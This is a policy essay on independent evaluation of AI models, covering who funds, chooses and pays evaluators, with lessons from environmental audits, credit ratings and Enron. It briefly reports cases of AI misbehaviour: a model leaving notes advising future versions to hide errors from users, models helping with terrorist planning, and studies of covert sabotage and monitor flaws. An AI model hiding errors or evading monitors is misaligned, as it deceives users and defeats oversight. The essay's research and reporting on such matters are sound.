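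Joy Buolamwini, then at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, designed Gender Shades to find errors that an average would hide. Earlier collections of faces contained few dark-skinned women, so a product that guessed a person's gender could fail badly on them and still score well overall. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and labelled each by gender and skin type. They then ran the photographs through commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

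No product was wrong more than 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men, but two of the three were wrong about a third of the time for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results before publishing them in early 2018. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), and added two companies.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
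|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three original companies had released new versions, and Microsoft said it had expanded its training data. The two newly added companies, which the first study had not named, had sold similar products over the same period, and their error rates were still high. This suggests that public naming, and not just general progress in the technology, contributed a lot to the improvement, although the comparison wasn't a controlled experiment.

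In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil society group, used the same kind of public access to run photographs of every member of Congress through Amazon's face-matching service, for $12.33. The service wrongly matched 28 members to police mugshots, and a disproportionate number of those members were people of colour. Amazon replied that the group had used the default confidence setting, which was lower than the one Amazon recommended for police. The objection was reasonable, but police forces could have used the default too.

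In June 2020 IBM withdrew from general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its service. Both decisions came during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audits were at most part of the cause, but they had given campaigners figures to cite.

The people who ran these audits knew which groups to check. Buolamwini began her research after face-detection software failed to detect her dark-skinned face. A developer with no such experience may never think to run such a test, and people wrongly matched to a mugshot are not its customers. Even so, outside evaluation covers some communities much better than others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research by Reuel and colleagues finding that people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's social effects.

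Gender Shades is also an easy case, because anyone could buy the products, the right answers were known, and 1,270 photographs were enough to reveal the fault. An advocacy group could not use this method to find out whether a model still in training would help someone make a chemical weapon.

### Safe harbour for independent testers

Even testing a public product can get a researcher into trouble. Someone checking whether a chatbot encourages self-harm has to type much what a user at risk would type, and someone checking its safeguards has to try to break them. Developers' terms of service often forbid such tests. The image company Midjourney suspended the accounts of Reid Southen, a film artist, while he was showing that its software could reproduce stills from well-known films.

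In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer researchers a legal and technical safe harbour. The legal part is a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. The technical part is a promise not to close their accounts, or at least to give them a fair appeal. A developer could let universities or other trusted bodies decide who qualifies, so that it would not choose its own critics. Speakers at a workshop that October broadly agreed that such protection was needed, according to Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton University blog. Software companies have long had comparable arrangements, but Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that AI has no settled procedure for reporting flaws.

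The protections on offer are patchy:

- **Companies.** By 2024 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all protected some security research, such as looking for ways to steal data. Anthropic and Meta kept the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published a standard promise that companies can adopt to cover AI testing more broadly.
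- **United States.** Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research as hacking. Copyright law has an exemption for security research too, but in 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend one for studying bias and other harmful outputs of AI. Such exemptions need renewing every three years.
- **United Kingdom.** A clause to reform the Computer Misuse Act was under discussion in September 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research.

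These measures mostly protect people who look for security flaws. Researchers who test a chatbot for racism or emotional manipulation have a weaker claim to protection, though civil society groups are best placed to do that work. Developers worry that criminals would pose as researchers. That is a reason to vet testers and require prompt reporting, but not to let the company under test decide who qualifies. A safe harbour also only stops a developer from punishing testers, without obliging it to give them logs, weights or a version of the model without refusals.

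### The AI Evaluator Forum

Evaluators who work with developers have tried to strengthen their position by agreeing on terms. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce's notice for the forum's public launch in San Diego, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from Transluce, AVERI, METR, SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, dates from December 2025 and sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation.

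SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, explains how it applies the standard. It asks for a model close to the one customers will use, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and write-up of its public reports. It accepts no payment that depends on the result, and it discloses its funding and other conflicts of interest. If it has too little access to judge a risk, it has to say so in its public report. Beyond the standard, it keeps a private set of questions and compares models' scores on these with their scores on its other questions to check whether answers have leaked.

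AEF-1 does not force a developer to agree to any of this, as SecureBio's four days with OpenAI's Astra model showed. But the public knows about that because SecureBio disclosed it under the standard, and a developer that gives every evaluator too little time will build up an embarrassing record. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR staff also contributed to STREAM, a separate standard for what companies should report about their own evaluations, which currently covers chemical and biological weapons.

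The forum's members wrote their own rules, and no outside body checks whether they follow them. The same complaint applies to companies that write their own safety standards. It is weaker here because the evaluators were mostly imposing duties on themselves, but it is a reason for a public accreditor to eventually adopt or replace AEF-1.

### Donors and ties to the industry

An evaluator without paying clients depends on donors. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). The figures are not quite comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. For example, METR announced about $17 million from a single funding initiative in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), which was more than its total contributions that year. AVERI, which is much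 smaller, had raised $7.5 million by its launch and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

Some of this money comes from donors with a stake in the results. AVERI's donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that could gain from a larger market in audits, and employees of leading AI companies. Brundage told Fortune that these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may well be right, but many employees of AI companies also own shares in them. METR refuses both payment from frontier developers and donations from their employees, and outsiders can trust this rule more easily than an assurance about donors' motives.

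Nonprofits can study questions that no client would pay for, but only if a donor will, so depending on a few donors can limit which questions evaluators ask. Epoch AI's *Support us* records that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, gave the research group $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. The same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, had earlier invited proposals for tests of AI agents' capabilities relevant to global catastrophes, and expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million. These were sensible things to fund, but a group that studied biased welfare software would have had to find funding elsewhere.

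METR's social ties have attracted more criticism than its donors. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* reports that METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that several funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many supporters in AI safety. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that METR works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

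METR's defenders can point out that almost everyone who understands frontier models well has worked at a company that builds them or knows people who do. Excluding them all would leave few competent evaluators. Barnes has said that she sold all her OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict of interest. METR's funders are also fairly varied, and include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute, so no AI company could easily cut off its income. A rule barring staff from assessing the work of close friends, partners and recent employers would address the most serious cases, much as California's 12-month rule does for registered auditors.

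### Access, size and upkeep

Dependence on developers for access is harder to fix. Dave Kasten of the nonprofit Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. In the same report, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said the companies "have all the bargaining power". Even informal contact with evaluators can lead to disputes. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC or wrote publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

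The usual reply is that a law can compel access without putting the government in charge of testing. MINT Research notes that the Illinois audit law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and require them to publish summaries. Nonprofits could do some of this auditing, though METR's policy would prevent it from taking a developer's fee unless the money came through a pooled fund.

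Size would then become the main constraint. METR had 20 employees in 2024 and still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. According to Business Standard, Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. Larger donations would therefore not quickly produce enough auditors for every frontier developer.

A small group can still have a large influence if others adopt its methods. METR advises the European AI Office on assessing loss of control, and it developed an early version of the policies under which many developers now promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. But METR has also helped companies write these policies, so if it later audited whether they were adequate, it would partly be judging its own work. It would be safer for METR to invent methods and for a different body to use them in routine audits.

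Universities have the opposite problem. They have plenty of researchers but little incentive to maintain a test. Researchers can get a publication and perhaps a job by creating a new benchmark, but they get very little credit for replacing leaked questions, correcting wrong answers and running the test on each new model. The doctoral student who built the test will also graduate. This leaves many tests that nobody maintains, and they are a poor basis for a regulator's threshold or a buyer's comparison.

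HELM shows that a university can maintain a test long after publishing it. Stanford kept adding models and releasing new versions for years after the first paper, supported by a research centre whose staff did not depend on a single project. Funders could make this more common by paying for maintenance as a separate job and crediting the people who do it. If a test becomes essential to regulation, a university could hand it to a national measurement institute, which has permanent staff and a reason to keep it accurate for decades.

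## The case for companies leading through voluntary commitments

Unlike nonprofit and university evaluators, frontier developers already have the models, the computing power to test them, the staff who built them, and plenty of money. They can also give outsiders access without waiting for a law. Supporters of company leadership therefore want developers to build most of the assurance ecosystem through their own commitments and shared standards, with governments adding rules later if necessary.

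### Why companies might go first

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in September 2026 that a company unsure whether a product is safe should not release it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. On this view, the developer is responsible for its product, and outside evaluators help it find problems it has missed.

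Some tests are also very hard for outsiders to run. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could retrain it to help with biological or cyber attacks. Few organisations outside the major AI companies could have run the necessary experiments, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI ran them itself and asked outside assessors to criticise its methods and results. It changed the experiments in response and published its reasons for rejecting the other suggestions.

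Rules written too early could lock in poor methods. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated a model as a chatbot that answers a user's questions. Developers now sell agents that use tools and work for hours. If a 2023 law had prescribed question-and-answer tests, it might have missed most of the ways agents go wrong.

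Companies can also quickly try several arrangements at once. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September to embed outside evaluators, and the company announced its partnership with Accenture six days later. California's governor had signed the state's two auditing laws three days before Amodei's promise, but the state agency responsible has until May 2027 to decide what qualifications verifiers need.

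The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objects to separate state auditing regimes. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so it might have to pay for several audits of the same safeguards, each with its own definitions and list of approved auditors. That is a good reason for having one national regime rather than fifty state ones, but not for letting companies skip audits. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has said the company would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed California's bills, according to CNBC.

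A law can also avoid requiring outdated methods by setting the outcome and leaving the tests to experts, as in a regulatory market. Outsiders can learn from trials of several arrangements only if they can see the terms and the results.

### Four questions about the commitments

The companies' commitments differ in who chooses the evaluator, who pays, who can publish, and what happens after a bad finding.

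| Arrangement | Who chose the evaluator? | Who paid? | Who could publish? | What followed a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; auditors report to a board committee | The committee should ensure a fix; no penalty |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | No settled rules | No settled rules |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI generally offers payment; METR refuses it | Assessors, within limits OpenAI agreed | No final reports yet |
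| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other | Each accepted the other | Each used its own staff | Both | Each said its newer models had improved |
| Frontier Model Forum | No outside evaluator | Members | The forum publishes guidance; members keep warnings private | Each member decides |

### The White House accord

President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. Each company would also work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*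 (2026). An independent committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

This resembles the way listed companies control their finances, with internal auditors, an external auditor and an audit committee. But the law requires listed companies to have the external audit, and shareholders can read the auditor's opinion. The accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and which standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted.

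Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). An industry body can police its members if it can inspect and expel them, but the accord did not create a body with those powers.

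*Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter AI Central, argues more harshly that the signatories gave up nothing, because they already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If Congress later turned the accord into law, they would already comply, while smaller competitors would have to pay to catch up. This probably understates the accord's effect, because the signatories have since accepted a deadline for hiring auditors.

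However, the accord may also have made it easier for OpenAI to give evaluators less than it had promised. On 12 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". The blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that when OpenAI announced its assessors in November, it cited the accord but not Altman's stronger promise.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

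Accenture is embedding staff from Faculty, its specialist AI business, at Anthropic. They will try to make models misbehave, assess whether the models act as Anthropic intends, and test safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about their release, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That would be about $200 million a year each, more than twice the budget of the UK AI Security Institute.

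Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it directly, and said the urgency of the work justified this. But it also conceded the main objection to the arrangement when it wrote that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources".

On the day Anthropic's partnership with Accenture was announced, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. One of their minimum conditions was that an evaluator have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, so it appears not to meet this condition. The partnership is not exclusive, so Accenture could learn from comparing several developers, but it would then have to keep several clients satisfied.

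METR's work at Anthropic is a better test of what voluntary access can achieve, because METR takes no money from AI companies. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report understated this acceleration. Boise State Public Radio reported that the findings worried researchers who fear that AI could soon build more powerful AI on its own. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had reached its own safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it attributed this to its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress.

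METR, an outside evaluator, published an unwelcome conclusion about Anthropic, which had given it access. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement of material they could not see.

### OpenAI's contracts in December 2026

OpenAI gave its four assessors separate tasks:

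- Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027.
- Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

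According to thezvi, none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. METR proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour than the one OpenAI accepted.

Assessors' right to publish has improved since 2025. Contract terms that OpenAI disclosed that year required assessors to get its written approval before publishing, and treated anything they learned from an unreleased model as confidential. Apollo will now publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

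Apollo cannot publish something an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can at least report the refusal. Transluce is more restricted because it cannot share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the company's most capable.

By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about access. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had taken the assessment's entire scope to be part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the planned access and that Apollo could ask for more. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could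 not reach a conclusion. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. An agreed standard for access would have given them a basis for judging the dispute.

OpenAI acts on some unfavorable findings. After METR and Redwood Research reported flaws in its monitoring system in the summer, OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to Reuters. OpenAI has also disclosed embarrassing results of its own, including that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

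*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September proposal from the research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. By comparison, Apollo's four-month pilot and Transluce's six-week pilot are temporary, so a company could pass both and then change its practices.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

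In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and each relaxed some of its safety filters to make this possible. Anthropic used an AI agent to simulate thousands of conversations with OpenAI's models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests, including requests for help planning terrorist attacks. In most of these cases a simple, direct request was enough.

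A competitor has an incentive to exaggerate such faults. Yet Bowman and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall. They also reported that it was the only model from either company that did not struggle with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users. The companies exchanged results before publishing them, which reduced misunderstandings and gave each a chance to correct the other.

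Competitors may also test each other's models badly without meaning to. Anthropic tested GPT-4o and o3 with software it had built for its Claude models, which is almost certainly why the two models made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also could not run tests that depended on seeing a model's private reasoning. Because the models were already on sale, neither company could use the results to stop a release.

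OpenAI (2025) reported that its next model, GPT-5, was substantially less sycophantic, and Anthropic reported improvements in Claude Opus 4.1, but each company was again evaluating its own model. Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising. They thought the practice of publishing tests for anyone to use would spread more easily. Anthropic has voluntarily supplied several of these public goods, including a test that measures whether a model can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing.

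### The Frontier Model Forum and competition law

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes guidance on topics such as safety frameworks and tests for biological risks. In 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This exchange is a club good, so smaller developers and the public may never hear the warnings. The forum does not audit its members, so it cannot tell outsiders which of them follow its guidance.

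Companies that want to go further together may run into competition law. American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The two developers in the earlier example, who were racing to release similar models, would both gain by agreeing to wait a month for testing. But their customers could argue that they had conspired to keep a better product off the market.

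Chatbot subscribers made a similar argument when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the company that now includes xAI) on 18 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that they say the companies' public support for slowing AI development amounts to an illegal agreement. Competitors can lawfully reach the same opinion separately, so the case will depend largely on whether the subscribers can show that the companies made an agreement.

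The legal risk depends on what companies do together. Publishing a common test doesn't restrict anyone's sales, but agreeing on release dates clearly could. Telling a competitor what an unreleased model can do is harder to classify, because it could prevent an accident but also reveal the company's plans.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work does not need to wait for one. A waiver would reassure cautious lawyers. But if it were broad, companies could protect agreements that kept prices up or shut out smaller rivals by calling them safety measures. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could list acceptable exchanges and leave courts free to punish the rest.

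Regulators may not be sympathetic. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors, according to AI Central. The signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported, but the president's signature does not exempt them from competition law. A legal duty to wait for test results would avoid this problem, because the companies would not have to agree on anything.

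### What companies have supplied

Companies have supplied test methods, money, computing power and, above all, access to unreleased models, which almost no public body can demand. They have supplied much less of what would restrict their own choices. They have no common threshold for an unacceptable risk and no shared body that can disqualify a careless evaluator. They also do not routinely let outsiders confirm that they have fixed a fault, or see the usage logs that would show how people misuse a product after release. Economic theory predicts much of this pattern, since a company benefits when an evaluator finds a fault early but gains little from giving that evaluator power over the company.

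Defenders can fairly reply that embedded evaluation is only a few months old and its terms are still changing, but voluntary terms can also get worse. Altman's promise of employee-like access became four narrower contracts in about two months, and his critics could do little but complain. Companies that have signed nothing, including the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models, have made no promise that critics could hold them to.

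The contracts may be most useful as models for legislation. For example, Apollo's right to tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions would suit any evaluator that has to protect trade secrets. California's new law does not guarantee its verifiers that right, but the legislature could add it without prescribing any tests.

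## Who pays, and whether paid evaluators can stay independent

An evaluator with a contractual right to publish may still hesitate to release an unfavorable report if doing so would mean losing its income. In most industries that use outside auditors, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement known as the auditee-pays model. In pollution control and finance, this model has biased results, and some reforms have reduced the bias. In AI, a developer can also punish an evaluator, even one it does not pay, by denying it further access.

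### The cost of an honest report

Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects the work to last four more years. It then discovers a serious fault. If it reports the fault, the developer will hire someone else, so honesty will cost it $8 million. If it leaves the fault out and somebody exposes the omission, it will lose $10 million through fines, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Leniency pays if

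$8 million > p × $10 million

where p is the probability of exposure. The evaluator therefore gains by going easy on the developer unless exposure is at least 80% likely, which is a great deal to expect of any regulator.

In the earlier example of a licensed verifier, a 10% chance of detection was enough to deter leniency because the licence was worth ten times as much as the client. An evaluator with many clients also risks losing much more than one client is worth. If it had 50 clients worth $8 million each and exposure would drive them all away, it would be risking $400 million to keep $8 million, so leniency would stop being profitable once the chance of exposure reached 2%. With two clients, the threshold would be 50%. An evaluator with only one client would lose the same $8 million by being honest as by being caught, so leniency would be profitable unless exposure was certain.

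Now suppose that a public agency picks the evaluator by lot each year and sets the fee in advance. The developer can no longer take away the $8 million, because it doesn't decide whether the evaluator gets future work. The left side of the inequality falls to zero, so even a small chance of exposure makes honesty the better choice. The developer could still offer a bribe, but it would have to exceed the evaluator's expected loss from exposure, which is $2 million if exposure is 20% likely and $5 million if it is 50% likely. Random assignment therefore works best when somebody also repeats part of the evaluator's work, which makes exposure more likely.

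Many evaluators would report the fault regardless of the consequences for them. But the incentive can also influence evaluators who never deliberately choose to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues warn of both conscious and unconscious bias towards results that please the client. AI evaluations leave plenty of room for such bias because evaluators have to decide how hard to test a model and which odd results to mention.

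### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of this reasoning comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and under the original system each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit, though doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently never took the measurements. This happened even though auditors had to renew their state certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certification for a false report.

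Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to try a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these private audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose about half the plants at random and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
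- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

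The remaining plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges recheck some of these plants too, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of the plants met the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boilers, but the rechecks found 59% over it. The auditors had reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit, low enough to comply without looking suspiciously good, for 73% of the plants. The rechecks found only 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

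The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants they had been randomly assigned to. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting remained, and auditors under the new system still reported too many plants as just below the limit.

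Plants also cut their pollution, by 28% on average according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research centre to which Duflo and her colleagues belong. The worst polluters cut the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. It did use those penalties, disconnecting the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. The White House accord on AI has no penalties, so a more truthful audit might change a developer's behaviour much less.

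Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Rechecks do little if a plant can still hire an auditor known for leniency, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to cover real measurements. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, because the pollution auditors reported jumped when the bonus began.

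The regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks as permanent policy in 2012 and put them into force in 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study. Software now assigns auditors to plants, so neither the auditors nor the officials choose. The plants again pay for the audits, but at a fixed price. Who pays therefore seems to matter less than who picks the auditor and sets the fee. India's national rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.

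### Bond ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors still paid S&P, it rated bonds lower on average than Moody's rated the same bonds. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the economy cannot explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

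The change was modest. In a summary of the work, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. The higher ratings could have been more accurate if S&P had been too harsh before, but then other bonds' ratings should have risen too.

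Long relationships between an agency and a client seem to make matters worse. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had been with an agency longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but defaulted just as often. Investors partly recognised this and paid less for those companies' bonds. AI evaluators also deal with the same few companies year after year, but their readers can't use a record of defaults to learn how much to discount a favourable report.

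Going back to investor-paid credit ratings would replace one bias with another. In an experiment summarised in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), people who rated companies for paying investors leaned towards ratings that suited those investors' positions. The effect was weaker when the rated company had sophisticated investors who could scrutinise the result. Large customers could pay for AI evaluations in the same way, but a bank that has built its services around one model might also prefer a reassuring report.

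Issuer payment did much more harm in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. Scholl says a bank that could not get the top AAA rating from one agency would take the deal to a more compliant rival. An agency that refused would lose business at once, while any penalty for leniency would come years later and never be large enough to threaten its survival.

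The agencies' errors did not come only from ignorance. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, a complicated type of bundled debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Training more AI evaluators, however necessary, would not correct this kind of error.

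In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge fees up front, so a bank could no longer withhold payment after a bad rating. California's SB 813 similarly forbids payment that depends on the result. Under the 2008 agreement, though, the bank could still go to a different agency the next time.

### Enron and the audit oversight board

The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to stop. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so more than half of the income Andersen risked by upsetting Enron came from consulting. Andersen's auditors also had to judge arrangements that its consultants had helped to design.

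Andersen had many other clients, and they left after the scandal. By the logic of the worked example, a firm with so much to lose should have been strict, but Brundage and colleagues point out that Andersen rewarded staff for keeping clients satisfied. The people in charge of a large account could therefore gain from leniency even while they put the whole firm at risk. The same could happen at a consultancy such as Accenture, which is large enough not to depend on one AI developer, although the team working for that developer might.

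Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services auditors could sell to companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects auditors' work, and investigates and fines them. Companies still chose and paid their auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but the proposal failed.

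The evidence on what the reform achieved is thin and mixed. According to Brundage and colleagues, it reduced some of the conflicts between consulting and auditing, but auditors still depended on their clients, and the board's inspectors have repeatedly found careless work and box-ticking. Those findings show that someone now checks auditors' work, but not how many frauds the inspections have deterred. Audits in general have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud.

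The act reduced the equivalent of the example's $8 million by limiting consulting, and the board raised the probability of exposure, but a company can still dismiss a strict auditor. The penalty also has to be large enough to deter misconduct. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined $745,000. That fine would not deter an evaluator with $8 million at stake even if detection were certain. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for AI would face the same problem unless it could impose heavier penalties or stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

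### How far these cases apply to AI

Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms for its 473 plants, but only six companies signed the White House accord, and only a handful of organisations can assess their most advanced models. An agency would therefore keep pairing the same evaluators and developers, however it drew the names, and a simple lottery might send a biology specialist to test a model for deception. The agency could draw separately for each type of risk, but for some risks it would have only one or two evaluators to draw from. Even so, assigning evaluators, which California may also do, would stop developers from choosing their own.

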